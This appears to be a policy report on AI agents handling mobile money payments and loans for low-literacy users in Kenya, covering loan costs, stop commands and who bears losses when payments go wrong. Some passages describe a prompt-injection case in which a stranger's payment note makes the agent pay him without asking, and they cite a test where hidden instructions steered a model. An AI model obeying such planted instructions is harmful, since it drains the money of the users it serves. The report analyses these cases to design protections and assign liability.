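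The switch would leave existing recurring mandates running. This keeps the rent paid, but it could be a serious gap for AI agents, because an agent that pays under one of those mandates could continue after the user thinks she has stopped everything. The stop command therefore has to cancel or suspend such an agent's mandates too, including any that reserve money for merchants.

Somebody with a basic phone can't use a single tap. The April paper suggested that customers could control their payments through a branch, phone banking or an automated phone menu, and the stop command should work through those channels too. The trader could dial a short free number and press one key, or say "stop" to the agent in Swahili. Ordinary code should recognise the word and send the command straight to the provider, because a language model might misread it or reply with a question. The provider should then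 tell her by voice whether any payment has already gone out.

She will sometimes stop her payments by accident, perhaps by shouting "stop" at a child. Restarting them takes a few minutes and her PIN, which is much less harm than a missed command could cause. If a thief has her phone, she also needs to be able to call from a neighbour's phone and prove who she is, for example with a separate stop code that can't be used to pay.

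### The trader's settings

The trader might agree to these settings with her agent. The amounts are examples, and she should be able to change them by voice.

| Request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 shillings to an approved recipient, if the past 24 hours' total stays under 1,500 | The agent pays and tells her afterwards |
| A larger amount to an approved recipient, or one that exceeds the total | The agent asks, and she enters her PIN |
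| A first payment to a new person | The agent asks, she enters her PIN, and the provider may hold the money for an hour |
| A higher limit or a new approved recipient | The change takes effect after a day |

Suppose the trader's sister calls from a clinic and asks her to send 5,000 shillings to a new number. She says her son is ill and she has lost her phone. The trader recognises the voice, but the number is new and the story is a common pretext, so the agent suggests paying the clinic directly. The medicine costs 1,200 shillings, which goes to the clinic's registered account immediately, and the other 3,800 is held for an hour while the trader calls her brother-in-law.

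## What changes when the action is a loan?

If the trader had only 2,000 shillings in her account when her sister called from the clinic, she couldn't have sent 5,000, by mistake or on purpose, without a loan. But her provider might lend her the other 3,000 within seconds. Credit removes the one limit every account has, its balance. If she can borrow 20,000 shillings, somebody who controls the agent or has fooled her can take 22,000 instead of 2,000.

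A bad loan is also harder to notice than a wrong transfer. The trader's balance goes up, and no one calls that evening to ask where the money is. The harm comes a month later, when she has to repay more than she received. To judge the loan beforehand, she has to combine a percentage, a tax and a date. The company whose software explains these to her may earn money if she accepts.

### What 5,000 shillings cost

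M-Shwari, which NCBA Bank offers through M-PESA, is a typical short mobile loan. According to NCBA's *M-Shwari Key Facts Document* (2019), the borrower has 30 days to repay and pays a fee of 7.5 percent of the loan, plus excise duty of 1.5 percent. Safaricom's *M-Shwari Terms & Conditions* give the same fee.

On a loan of 5,000 shillings, the fee is 375 shillings and the duty is 75, so borrowing costs 450. According to NCBA's *Change of Excise Duty Collection Process FAQs* (2024), the bank now collects the duty when it pays out the loan instead of at repayment. The trader would therefore receive 4,925 shillings and owe 5,375. The table shows what happens if she borrows on 5 December and pays nothing back.

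| Date | What the bank does | What she owes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December | Pays out 4,925 shillings | 5,375 |
| 4 January (day 30) | Expects full repayment | 5,375 |
| 5 January (day 31) | Extends the loan, charges a second fee with duty, and locks her M-Shwari savings up to the amount of the debt | 5,825 |
| 4 February (day 61) | Takes the debt from those savings | Whatever they don't cover |
| 4 April (day 120) | Reports her to a credit bureau | The same |

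The two published documents differ slightly on the second fee. The key facts sheet bases it on the unpaid principal, while the contract bases it on the outstanding amount including the first fee, which would add about 34 shillings. An agent should get the exact figure from the lender instead of calculating it from a web page.

The lock on her savings could also frighten her. If she tries to withdraw them, she gets an "insufficient funds" message, although the money is still there. An agent that just reads this message aloud would tell her that her savings are gone.

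The loan costs 450 shillings for 30 days on the 4,925 received, or about 111 percent a year (450 ÷ 4,925 × 365 ÷ 30). In TechCabal's *M-PESA's next act begins where banks still fall short*, a Safaricom executive says that digital loans can cost 60 percent to more than 100 percent a year. The same article puts the average commercial lending rate at 14.7 percent. At that rate, the trader's loan would cost about 60 shillings for the month, but a bank would probably turn her down.

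Because the fee is flat, repaying early makes the loan more expensive per day. If she repays after ten days, she still pays 450 shillings, equivalent to about 333 percent a year. If she tops up the loan, M-Shwari charges the fee on the whole amount. The key facts sheet doesn't make clear whether this fee replaces the first one or is added to it. If it is added, borrowing an extra 1,000 shillings would cost her 540.

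### The same loan, spoken

A yearly rate helps a program rank lenders, but it doesn't help the trader decide whether to borrow for a month. She needs to know what comes in, what goes out and when:

"You will get 4,925 shillings today. By Monday the fourth of January, the first Monday of the new year, you must pay back 5,375. The loan costs you 450 shillings. If you pay late, you will owe 5,825, and the bank can lock your savings. If you don't borrow, you pay nothing."

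Code should fill in these figures from the lender's offer, as it does for a payment. The agent should state the amount the borrower will receive, because it differs from the amount she asked for. A trader who borrows 5,000 shillings to send to her sister receives 4,925, so she is 75 short even before the transfer fee.

### How borrowers fare in Kenya

About a third of the people in the Kenyan market survey had used mobile loans. Blackmon and colleagues report that 55 percent of these borrowers had failed to repay a loan on time in the past 12 months. A third had several loans at once, and they were more likely to have repaid late.

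The survey also found that 35 percent of borrowers regretted taking on debt and 48 percent had cut spending on food to repay it. Its summary describes both figures as shares of loan users, but the detailed results also count people who had used overdrafts, credit cards or instalment plans. A third of this wider group had been harassed by debt collectors, and women were more likely than men to have cut back on food and school fees.

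These figures show that many borrowers have little to spare when repayment falls due, but they don't prove that the loans caused the hardship. A family whose income falls sharply may borrow and eat less, and would have eaten less without the loan too. The average loan from regulated digital lenders also rose 17.4 percent in a year, to 16,341 shillings (about $126) in December 2025, according to Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food*.

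About 40 percent of the survey's respondents had used an overdraft, and some had never knowingly signed up for one. This matters for an AI agent because a payment that triggers an overdraft is also a loan. Under Safaricom's *Fuliza Terms and Conditions*, the service lends money when a customer's M-PESA balance is too low for a payment, and charges up to 30 shillings for each day the debt is unpaid. In October 2026 Safaricom extended overdrafts to small traders, who can now spend from an empty business wallet (Diarra, 2026, *Safaricom Launches Fuliza Ya Pochi on 22 Oct*).

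### Knowing the terms did not reduce borrowing

Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, tested whether people borrow more carefully when they understand the price. They studied Kutchova, a loan on Airtel's mobile money service in Malawi. Most customers could borrow only about $1.40. The fee was 10 percent for 15 days, and borrowers fully repaid just 38 percent of loans on time. Only 29 percent of the borrowers surveyed knew the exact fee, and fewer than half knew there was a late fee.

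The researchers randomly divided 26,467 newly eligible customers into four groups. One group got an automated 15-minute phone lesson about a shopkeeper deciding whether to borrow, followed by three text messages with the loan terms. A second got only the texts. A third got a short call that mentioned the loan but taught nothing, and the fourth got no contact.

About half of the people offered the lesson took it. Three months later, 30 percent of the group without contact knew about the 10 percent fee, and the share was 18 percentage points higher in the lesson group. The texts alone had no measurable effect on what people knew, so a lender that discloses its terms by text may not be informing its borrowers.

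But the lesson slightly increased borrowing. Over nine months, the share of people who took out a loan rose 1.9 percentage points from 40.6 percent, and the share who defaulted at least once rose 1.6 points from 19.7 percent. Borrowers were no more likely to repay a given loan on time. Two-thirds of those who completed the lesson said it had made the loan seem cheaper than they had thought, so some had probably avoided borrowing because they overestimated the price.

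The lesson was seriously flawed because it taught the late fee in Airtel's published terms, 2.5 percent, when the lender actually charged 12.5 percent. The researchers couldn't have known this until they received the loan data. Brailovskaya and colleagues doubt that the error explains the extra borrowing, since most people didn't know there was a late fee. An accurate lesson might still have put more people off borrowing. An AI agent that reads out published terms could mislead its users in the same way, so the operator should compare the terms with what borrowers were charged.

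The loans themselves did no visible harm. Customers whose credit scores were just high enough to borrow were 12 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with their finances than those who just missed the cutoff, and most other outcomes barely differed. This is reassuring for loans of $1.40 but is weak evidence about the effects of a $126 loan.

### Ten hours' wait in Mexico

Delaying a loan may help a borrower more than explaining it. A Mexican online lender paid out approved loans in batches, two to four times a day, so applicants who just missed a batch waited about ten hours longer than those who just made it. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023) compared the two groups in *Too Fast, Too Furious?* and found that the extra wait reduced defaults by 21 percent.

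The study covered 11,512 loans of about $75 to $150. It wasn't a randomised trial, but applicants didn't know about the batches and couldn't time their applications around them. The main weakness is that Burlando and colleagues had to infer the cutoff times from the payment records, and they left out loans submitted in the 20 minutes after each inferred cutoff.

Nobody knows why the wait helped. Borrowers may have used the time to plan their repayment. They may also have talked to their families, which could explain why the effect was large for married women and absent for unmarried ones. Less happily, some may have needed the money at once, borrowed it elsewhere and repaid the late loan with it. The study can't rule this out because its records show only this lender's loans.

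A wait may also do little for low-literacy users like the trader, even if it helps better-off borrowers. Repayment rose by 7.9 percentage points among borrowers with above-median incomes but by only 2.8 points among the poorer half, and that smaller increase could easily be chance.

### Who earns when she borrows

A lender's agent can gain from talking the trader into a loan, while a payment agent gains little from an extra transfer. TechCabal reports that Safaricom plans to expand lending on M-PESA, with banks supplying the money and Safaricom helping with credit scoring and collections. Safaricom already uses payment histories to set overdraft limits. An agent with the same data could tell that the trader runs short every January, when school fees are due, and offer her a loan on the morning she has to pay them.

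The lender's interests also differ from the borrower's after the loan is made. Brailovskaya and colleagues note that Kutchova's most profitable customers were those who paid late and incurred fees. When Airtel advertised the loan in July 2019, customers took out more than 2,000 loans in one day, compared with about 1,000 in a normal week. They repaid these loans less reliably, and the lender recovered less than it had lent. Pushing loans can therefore hurt both borrower and lender, but a company that pays its staff or software partners per loan may still do it.

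Language models can pass such pressure on, as the shopping test by Debi and colleagues showed. This evidence is indirect because the test involved shoes rather than loans, and the hidden instruction came from an outside merchant. But a lender that runs its own agent doesn't need to hide the instruction, because it can write "recommend our loan" into the operator's rules.

The agent should say "The company that runs this service earns money if you borrow", but a user with only one lender can do little with that information, and 76 percent of the Kenyan mobile loan users had only ever used one. It would be better to give the model no information about which lenders pay the operator a commission. Ordinary code can rank the available loans by total cost for the amount and time the trader needs, and the model can then explain the ranking.

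### Before the agent borrows

The agent should not treat an order to pay as permission to borrow. If the trader asks to send 5,000 shillings and has only 4,000, the agent should tell her she doesn't have enough and offer to send less or wait. It should discuss a loan only if she asks how else she could find the money. This also helps protect her from fraud, because a scammer who persuades her to send more than she has would also have to persuade her to borrow.

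Permission to pay should never include permission to borrow. An automatic overdraft would break this rule, so the agent has to check that the user's balance covers both the amount and the fee before it sends anything, and the provider should let it mark a payment as "never overdraw". M-Shwari's contract treats a customer who selects "Accept" as having read and understood the terms, so an agent that selects it for her would falsely record that she had read and understood them. She should accept each loan herself, with her PIN, after hearing the terms.

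The agent should always present not borrowing as a real option, with its own consequences. If 5,000 shillings of stock would earn the trader an extra 4,000 over the month, paying 450 to borrow the money is worthwhile. If the money is for a phone that she could buy in February without a loan, waiting saves her the 450. The agent can ask what the loan is for, but it shouldn't guess at her profits to make the loan look better.

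The agent should then ask one question, such as "How much will you have to pay back in January?" If she answers 5,000, she has missed the fee, and the agent explains it again. A correct answer shows that she heard the terms, just as repeating back the details of a payment does. The Malawi trial gives no reason to expect that she will borrow less or repay sooner, but the agent should still ask, because otherwise she may be agreeing to a price she doesn't know.

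### If she needs the money tonight

Every extra step could keep somebody from getting medicine, and this objection is serious because small loans do help in a crisis. Brailovskaya and colleagues cite research by Suri and others finding that M-Shwari improved Kenyan households' ability to cope with shocks. In Malawi, the lender sometimes rejected loans because it had run out of funds, and about half of the borrowers it rejected for this reason gave up some or all of what they had planned to buy.

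Most loans aren't for emergencies, though. In Kenya, 18 percent of mobile loan users had used their latest loan for an emergency, and in Malawi only about 3 percent of borrowers had used theirs for a medical emergency. The spoken terms, the comparison and the question together take perhaps a minute, which is a short delay even at night. A compulsory wait is much longer. The ten-hour delay in Mexico prevented about 6 defaults per 100 loans. If 18 of those 100 loans were for emergencies, as in Kenya, the lender would delay about three emergency loans for each default it prevented. This is a rough estimate because the two countries' borrowers differ, but preventing one default doesn't justify delaying three loans if the need is medical. The agent should offer to wait until morning and let her decline.

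A right to cancel protects her without delaying the money. For example, she could return the 4,925 shillings by the following evening and owe nothing more, or at most one day's share of the cost, 15 shillings. The lender also has to waive the fee, or cancelling is worth little. The Mexican lender charged interest for the full term no matter how early the borrower repaid, and borrowers repaid only 8 percent of loans within a week.

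Cancellation can't help once the borrower has spent the money, so it protects a tempted borrower less than a wait would. It works best for a loan she never meant to take, such as one the agent arranged after mishearing her or one a relative took out with her PIN. She may not know about such a loan, so the provider should call her the next morning, tell her about it, and let her cancel by pressing a key.

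The evidence from Malawi suggests that the agent could also help some borrowers avoid late fees by reminding them to repay. About a fifth of the loans that borrowers there failed to repay on time were repaid within a day of the deadline, because the money was already in the account and the lender took it automatically, along with the 12.5 percent late fee. On 3 January the agent should tell the trader that 5,375 shillings are due the next day and ask whether to pay now.

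## Who bears the loss when a payment made through an agent is wrong?

Limits, holds and careful questions make losses rarer and smaller, but some wrong payments will still go through. Suppose the trader has a bad month:

- She asks her AI agent to send a supplier 500 shillings (*mia tano*), and it hears 5,000 (*elfu tano*). She is counting change when it reads out the draft payment, and she says "send".
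- A stranger sends her ten shillings with a note that tells the agent to pay him 5,000, and the agent does so without asking her.
- A caller persuades her that he paid her 5,000 shillings by mistake, and she tells the agent to send the money back.

She loses about the same amount each time, but the law may treat the three losses differently, because liability under most payment law depends on whether the customer authorised the payment.

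A payment is authorised if the account holder agreed to it, or if someone she allowed to pay for her made it. It is unauthorised if somebody made it without her permission, such as a thief with her card. The provider usually bears most of the loss from an unauthorised payment because its security failed, and the account holder bears the loss from an authorised one because she chose to make it. Lawmakers drew this distinction for cards and PINs. It is hard to apply when an AI agent makes a wrong payment, because the account holder gave the agent permission to pay but never wanted that payment.

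### Regulation E and the borrowed card

In the United States, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation E governs electronic transfers from personal accounts. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer gained nothing from it.

How much she can lose then depends on how fast she reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that a thief has her debit card. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. She bears $500 of the $700 loss. If she had reported the theft within two business days, she would have borne at most $50. If she still hasn't reported it 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the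 first theft, she can also lose everything the thief takes from then until she reports it, if an earlier report would have stopped him.

Some of the rules suit low-literacy users. The customer can report by phone, and somebody else can report for her. Writing her PIN on the card doesn't increase her share of the loss. But the 60-day deadline runs from a written statement. The bank has to extend it for a good reason, and Benton's examples are a hospital stay and long travel. It is unclear whether being unable to read the statement also counts.

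Regulation E might not protect the trader, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes. Business payments fall under state law. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, state law can bind a customer to an order she didn't authorise if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith.

The rule that matters most for AI agents covers a customer who gives a relative or colleague her card or code. If that person goes beyond what she allowed, the customer is fully liable until she tells the bank that the permission has ended.

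Goodwin also applies this rule to software and considers the position between customer and bank "largely settled". That seems too strong. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from a lobby group for American retail banks, concludes only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes, while Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, although the company that runs it is an organisation.

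If an outside company runs the agent and holds the user's credentials, a transfer of 5,000 shillings when she said 500 looks like the case of the relative who overspent, and the user pays. If her own bank runs the agent, she has given no outsider access, and the bank arguably has to correct the mistake. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* include an "incorrect" transfer among the errors a bank must correct. Who pays may therefore depend on which company runs the agent, which the user may not know.

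The planted note is harder to classify. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster hacks into a customer's phone and pays from her mobile wallet. The customer could argue that manipulating her agent is equivalent. The bank could answer that nobody broke in, and that an agent she had given access to her account exceeded its permission.

In the false refund, the user ordered the payment herself, so Regulation E doesn't protect her and she bears the loss. If the caller had used the same lie to get her to read out a code and then made the transfer himself, the bank would have borne the same loss. That transfer would have been unauthorised, because the CFPB doesn't count giving up a code under deception as granting access.

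### Refunds for people who were tricked

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in removing that difference. Since October 2024, payment companies there have had to refund people who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The Payments Association's *The PSR’s new fraud refund rules* gives a five-day deadline for refunds. The sender's and the recipient's providers each pay half. The customer has 13 months to report the fraud, and her provider may deduct an excess of up to £100.

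The provider can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's policy (PSR, 2023), neither this exception nor the excess applies to vulnerable customers. Guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists poor literacy and numeracy among the things that can make a customer vulnerable, so many low-literacy users should qualify.

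In practice, the provider has to notice that a customer is vulnerable. Frontier Economics, which evaluated the policy for the regulator, found that some firms identified a vulnerable customer in 2 percent of claims and others in 38 percent. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none. If an AI agent clicks past a written warning without reading it aloud, the provider's records will show that the user saw the warning and paid anyway. The agent should read every warning aloud, and with the user's permission it could tell the provider in advance that the user can't read.

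The excess would also need to be much smaller for poorer users. The median fraud loss in the Kenyan market survey was $19, so the typical victim would get nothing back under a £100 excess.

The British scheme requires that someone deceived the customer, and the false refund is the only one of the trader's three losses that clearly qualifies. Nobody deceived her when the agent misheard. Whoever planted the note deceived only the agent, unless the note also made the agent describe a false bill to the trader, who then approved it.

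For these cases, Britain has only its older rules about consent, and commentators disagree about what they mean. Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* contends that UK law broadly treats the AI agent's mistake as the customer's own. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* warns that providers may instead have to refund a customer who plausibly claims "my agent did it but I didn't ask them to". The government hasn't settled the matter. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026) asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for AI agents.

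### Europe, India, Singapore and Kenya

The European Union's 2015 payment rules mainly protect customers against unauthorised payments. Replacement rules would also make providers refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, but in July 2026 HM Treasury still described the agreement on them as provisional. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name the payer gives with the name on the recipient's account. If the bank warns of a mismatch and the customer pays anyway, she generally has no claim against the bank, which is reasonable only if she understood the warning.

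In India, the RBI's 2017 rules on unauthorised payments protect a customer fully if the bank was at fault. If neither she nor the bank was at fault, she bears no loss as long as she reports the payment within three working days of the bank's alert. A customer who shared her PIN bears the whole loss until she reports the payment, which is harsh on users who need a helper to enter their PIN. In February 2026 the RBI announced a plan to compensate victims of small frauds by up to 25,000 rupees. It was revising many of its fraud rules that year, so the amounts in the older rules may have changed.

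Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, can make telecoms companies as well as banks liable for losses from phishing, in which a fraudster uses a fake message or website to get a customer's login details and then empties her account. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending alerts, the bank pays. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed to block fake sender names, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover payments that victims make themselves, although most scams reported in Singapore involve such payments.

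Kenya's 2014 payment regulations make a provider liable for what its cash agents do on its behalf, but they have no equivalent of the American caps or the British refund. The trader therefore depends mostly on her contract, which is unlikely to protect her. If a Kenyan court treated a provider's AI agent like one of its cash agents, the provider would bear the loss from the misheard payment. The comparison does not hold if an independent company runs the AI agent.

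| Rules | Refund if she was tricked into paying? | What she can lose in a covered case | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Regulation E | No | $50, $500 or more, depending on when she reports | People she gave access to, business accounts |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Yes, if she reports within 13 months | Up to £100, and anything above £85,000 | Gross negligence unless she is vulnerable, payments abroad or to crypto exchanges |
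| European Union, 2015 | Generally no | Up to €50 if she reports within 13 months | Gross negligence |
| India, 2017 | No | Nothing within 3 working days, up to 5,000–25,000 rupees within 7 | Carelessness, such as sharing a PIN |
| Singapore, 2024 | No | Nothing if the bank or telecoms company failed in a duty, otherwise everything | Scams other than phishing |

### Errors made in dealing with a firm's software

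American states have another remedy, which doesn't depend on whether the customer authorised the transaction. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law. Under section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can cancel the result if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* enacts this section as state law.

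She has to tell the other party promptly once she learns of the error, and take reasonable steps to return anything she received. She must not have used it or benefited from it. The firm can't remove this right in its contract.

The drafters were thinking of orders for goods, where a buyer might type 1,000 instead of 100. They wanted to encourage firms to add a confirmation step, so the rule doesn't apply to firms that offer one. With an AI agent, the rule may oddly protect the trader better against her own errors than against the system's. If she says "five thousand" when she means 500 and the agent pays at once, the error is hers and section 10 may help. If she says "five hundred" and the software records 5,000, the error is the system's, and she has to rely on the less certain general law of mistake.

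The right also helps less when the money has gone to a stranger. She can cancel her order with the firm she dealt with, but section 10 doesn't take the money out of the stranger's account, and it is unclear whether a court would apply the section to a bare transfer. The right doesn't help if her own agent orders the wrong thing from a shop, since she never dealt with the shop's system.

Ghana and Tanzania have similar laws. Under Ghana's *Electronic Transactions Act, 2008*, a contract containing a person's material error isn't valid if the electronic agent gave her no "easy opportunity" to prevent or correct the error and she meets conditions like the American ones. Tanzania's *Electronic Transactions* Act of 2015 requires automated systems to give people a chance to correct input errors. If a system doesn't, the person can withdraw the message.

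The word "easy" could matter a great deal to low-literacy users. A written confirmation screen arguably gives someone who can't read it an opportunity to correct an error, but hardly an easy one. An operator that wants to rely on its confirmation step would be much safer if the user could hear the draft and change it by voice.

### Little guidance, and contracts that fill the gap

American regulators have mostly left AI agents to existing law. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association noted that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on AI agents in consumer payments, and it expected no quick change. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells software for payment disputes, found no Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It also reports nonbinding remarks from September in which Andrew Ferguson, chairman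 of the Federal Trade Commission, said it was not the time for new laws on AI agents but warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

According to Goodwin, Visa already requires companies that offer payments through AI agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep records. Following these rules probably protects a company from fines by the network, but not from a claim by a user whose agent exceeded its permission. The rules also don't help the trader, whose transfers don't run over a card network.

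Operators can use their terms of service to place responsibility on the user. Grok Bot is an AI agent that phones businesses and negotiates bills for its subscribers. Its terms make users legally responsible for its calls, including compliance with laws on recording and automated calling, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). An operator could write the same clause for payments. In the United States, the CFPB states that no agreement can waive a consumer's rights under the law behind Regulation E, but such a clause could still block a claim against the operator for an error that the regulation doesn't cover.

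A user who can't read the terms has no practical way to object to them. An operator that wants her to bear a risk should at least tell her so aloud, in one sentence, before she first pays.

### Placing the loss where someone can prevent it

A common principle in the economics of law is to put a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. For a misheard amount, that is almost always the operator, which chooses the speech software, the confirmation question and the limits.

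In the earlier example, raising the share of wrong drafts that users catch from 30 to 90 percent cut wrong payments from 70 to 10 per 10,000 drafts. If each wrong payment is 5,000 shillings and nobody recovers the money, the average loss per draft falls from 35 shillings to 5. An operator that bears the losses therefore saves 30 shillings per draft by improving its questions. If the user bears them, the operator saves nothing by improving the questions, and the user can't improve them herself.

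The company that developed the language model can make it harder to manipulate, but it doesn't see the user's contacts or set her limits. It makes sense for the operator to pay her first and then recover part of the loss from the developer if the model was at fault. Contracts alone may not achieve this. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift such risks onto the AI platform while smaller ones lack the leverage, and a small Kenyan operator would have similarly little leverage with a large AI company.

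Telecoms companies control SIM replacement, so they should pay when an employee hands a user's number to a thief. The recipient's provider opened the account that received the stolen money and may be able to freeze it. British providers had little financial reason to look for accounts receiving stolen money before they had to pay half of each refund. Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest rates of fraud received, relative to their payments, cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so the refund policy probably caused only part of this difference.

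Total losses to this type of fraud over Britain's main transfer system fell by 21 percent, or £73 million a year. There was no comparison group, because the rules applied to every firm at once. Some fraud also moved elsewhere. Losses on payments abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

#### Spreading the cost

A large company can bear a loss more easily than a trader can, even when nobody could have prevented it. The Kenyan survey found an average fraud loss of $9.08 a year, so a provider could refund every victim by charging each user about 76 cents a month. That may be good value for someone with little cash in reserve, but it is a real cost to people who make only a few small payments, so a fee that rises with the amount sent would be fairer than a flat one.

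#### Careless users and false claims

In the first year of Britain's new refund regime, Frontier Economics found no evidence that people took less care because they expected a refund. That is the usual objection to refunds, and *Implications of the new regime*, by the consultancy FINTRAIL, had predicted it would happen. Providers rejected about 4 percent of claims for lack of caution and only 0.2 percent because the customer had invented the fraud, although some providers suspected more false claims than they could prove.

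This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 24 percent of British consumers knew about the policy, and a protection people have never heard of can't make them careless. An AI agent that told every user about her right to a refund would be a harder test. But carelessness matters less when the error is the agent's own. A trader gains nothing from letting the agent mishear her, and even with a refund she loses time and perhaps a supplier's goodwill.

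A user could still order a payment and later falsely blame the agent. The operator holds the evidence, so it should have to produce it. Goodwin advises that a voice prompt alone is not enough, and that the record must establish what the customer reviewed and authorised. In the trader's case, the operator would have to keep her spoken order, the draft as she heard it and her answers. If it has deleted these records, it should lose the dispute.

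#### Poor customers as a liability

Refund duties could also hurt the people they are meant to help, because a provider that pays for losses has a reason to turn away low-literacy users if they make more mistakes or fall for more scams. FINTRAIL predicted that British banks would drop vulnerable customers. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees shared this worry, but its evaluation found no clear sign of serious harm to the market in the first year. Most firms' annual refund bills fell or rose by less than 0.5 percent of revenue, while one firm's rose by 2.6 percent.

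The British figures are an uncertain guide for mobile money, where the sums are far smaller. British firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on extra fraud prevention, claims handling and compliance, while the number of scams fell by about 34,800, which works out to roughly £1,300 to £1,600 for each fewer scam. That is worthwhile when the average scam costs about £2,100, but it would not be when the average Kenyan victim loses about $65. A provider serving poor users needs much cheaper measures, such as automatic balance checks, and a refund process that costs less than the refund.

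Providers could reduce the incentive to exclude customers by paying refunds from a common fund. If each contributed according to the total value of its payments, a provider that accepted the trader would pay no more than one that turned her away. But a common fund also weakens the incentive to prevent fraud, so providers whose losses are unusually high for the kinds of customers they serve should pay extra.

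#### The trader's three losses

Under these principles, the operator would refund the 4,500 shillings that the agent overpaid by mishearing her. Her distracted "send" should not change that, because the operator chose to rely on one word in a noisy market. If she had also answered "five notes of a thousand" when the agent asked for the amount, the operator would have a good case for refusing the refund.

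The operator would also refund the 5,000 shillings that the agent sent because of the planted note, and could claim against the model's developer. For the false refund, her provider and the fraudster's provider would share the loss, and the operator would contribute if the agent had skipped the check for an incoming payment. An excess of 5 percent would cost her 250 shillings, enough to discourage careless claims without wiping out a small refund.

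She may not know which of these things happened, or that several companies were involved. So her mobile money provider should reimburse her first and divide the cost with the other companies afterwards.

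## How can a user who cannot write a complaint get money back?

A right to a refund does not help the trader if nobody reports the wrong payment in time, because a provider can usually return money only while it is still in the recipient's account. M-PESA used to show the recipient's name only after a payment. According to CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers*, in most cases the unintended recipient had withdrawn the money or sent it on before the sender reached customer service.

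The trader usually learns of a mistake only in the evening, so even a provider that acts within ten minutes of a complaint is acting hours after the mistake. The AI agent can prevent most of that delay by reading the provider's receipt aloud as soon as it arrives.

### Few complain, and fewer get money back

In the Kenyan market survey, 43 percent of people who had lost money to fraud, unexpected fees or poor service in the past year sought help. Blackmon and colleagues found that 41 percent of people who sought help after losing money recovered some or all of it. If both rates apply to the same people, about 18 in 100 who lose money get any of it back. In Uganda the rates were 27 and 20 percent, which gives about 5 in 100. These estimates are rough because the recovery rates also cover other losses, such as payments to wrong numbers.

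Complaining also costs money. Thirty-six percent of the Kenyan help-seekers spent money on their case, for things such as airtime or travel, at an average of $3.09. In Uganda, nearly a fifth did, at an average of $4.32. A complaint that costs $4.32 and has a 20 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the victim lost at least $21.60, even if success brings back the whole sum. The median fraud loss in Uganda was $22, so many victims may be right to give up.

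Other users don't know how to complain. Blackmon and colleagues found that among Ugandans whom a cash agent had overcharged, 53 percent thought the provider should compensate them, 18 percent would have known how to complain formally, and 4 percent did so. Better-educated and more financially literate Ugandans were more likely to recover lost money, but the survey doesn't show whether they handled their complaints better or had losses that were easier to reverse.

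### Two figures for wrong numbers

In the November 2025 edition of the Kenyan survey, Blackmon and colleagues reported that 68 percent of those who had sent money to a wrong number could not get it back. The July 2026 update still has 68 percent in its summary but has 32 percent on the detailed results page. It ends with a note that some figures have changed but doesn't list them. The two numbers add up to 100, so somebody may have confused the share who recovered the money with the share who didn't.

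The heading on the detailed page still states that most people could not recover the money, which is consistent with the 68 percent figure. Results from neighbouring countries are also consistent with it. The figure was 58 percent in Uganda, and IPA's *Tanzania 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) found 71 percent in Tanzania.

Other Kenyan results fit better if 32 percent, rather than 68 percent, of users who sent money to a wrong number failed to recover it. In the 2021 survey, 35 percent of users had made this mistake. A failure rate of 68 percent would mean that 24 percent of all users lost money this way within a year, compared with 11 percent at a failure rate of 32 percent. In 2025, 10 percent had lost money in the past year for reasons other than fraud, unexpected fees or overcharging.

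Wrong payments may also have become rarer since 2021. TechCabal's *Safaricom’s big fix* reports that M-PESA reversal requests fell from 12,000 to 4,000 a day after Safaricom improved Hakikisha, which shows the recipient's name before a payment. If wrong payments also fell by two-thirds, a 68 percent failure rate would mean that 8 percent of users lost money, which is also plausible. An operator should therefore plan for the worse figure.

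### Two hours on M-PESA

Suppose the trader's 5,000 shillings go to Peter Otieno, a stranger, at nine o'clock. After the 25-second menu option expires, she has to ask Safaricom for a reversal. Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal* describes how to do this by text message, in either of two apps, or through Zuri, a WhatsApp assistant.

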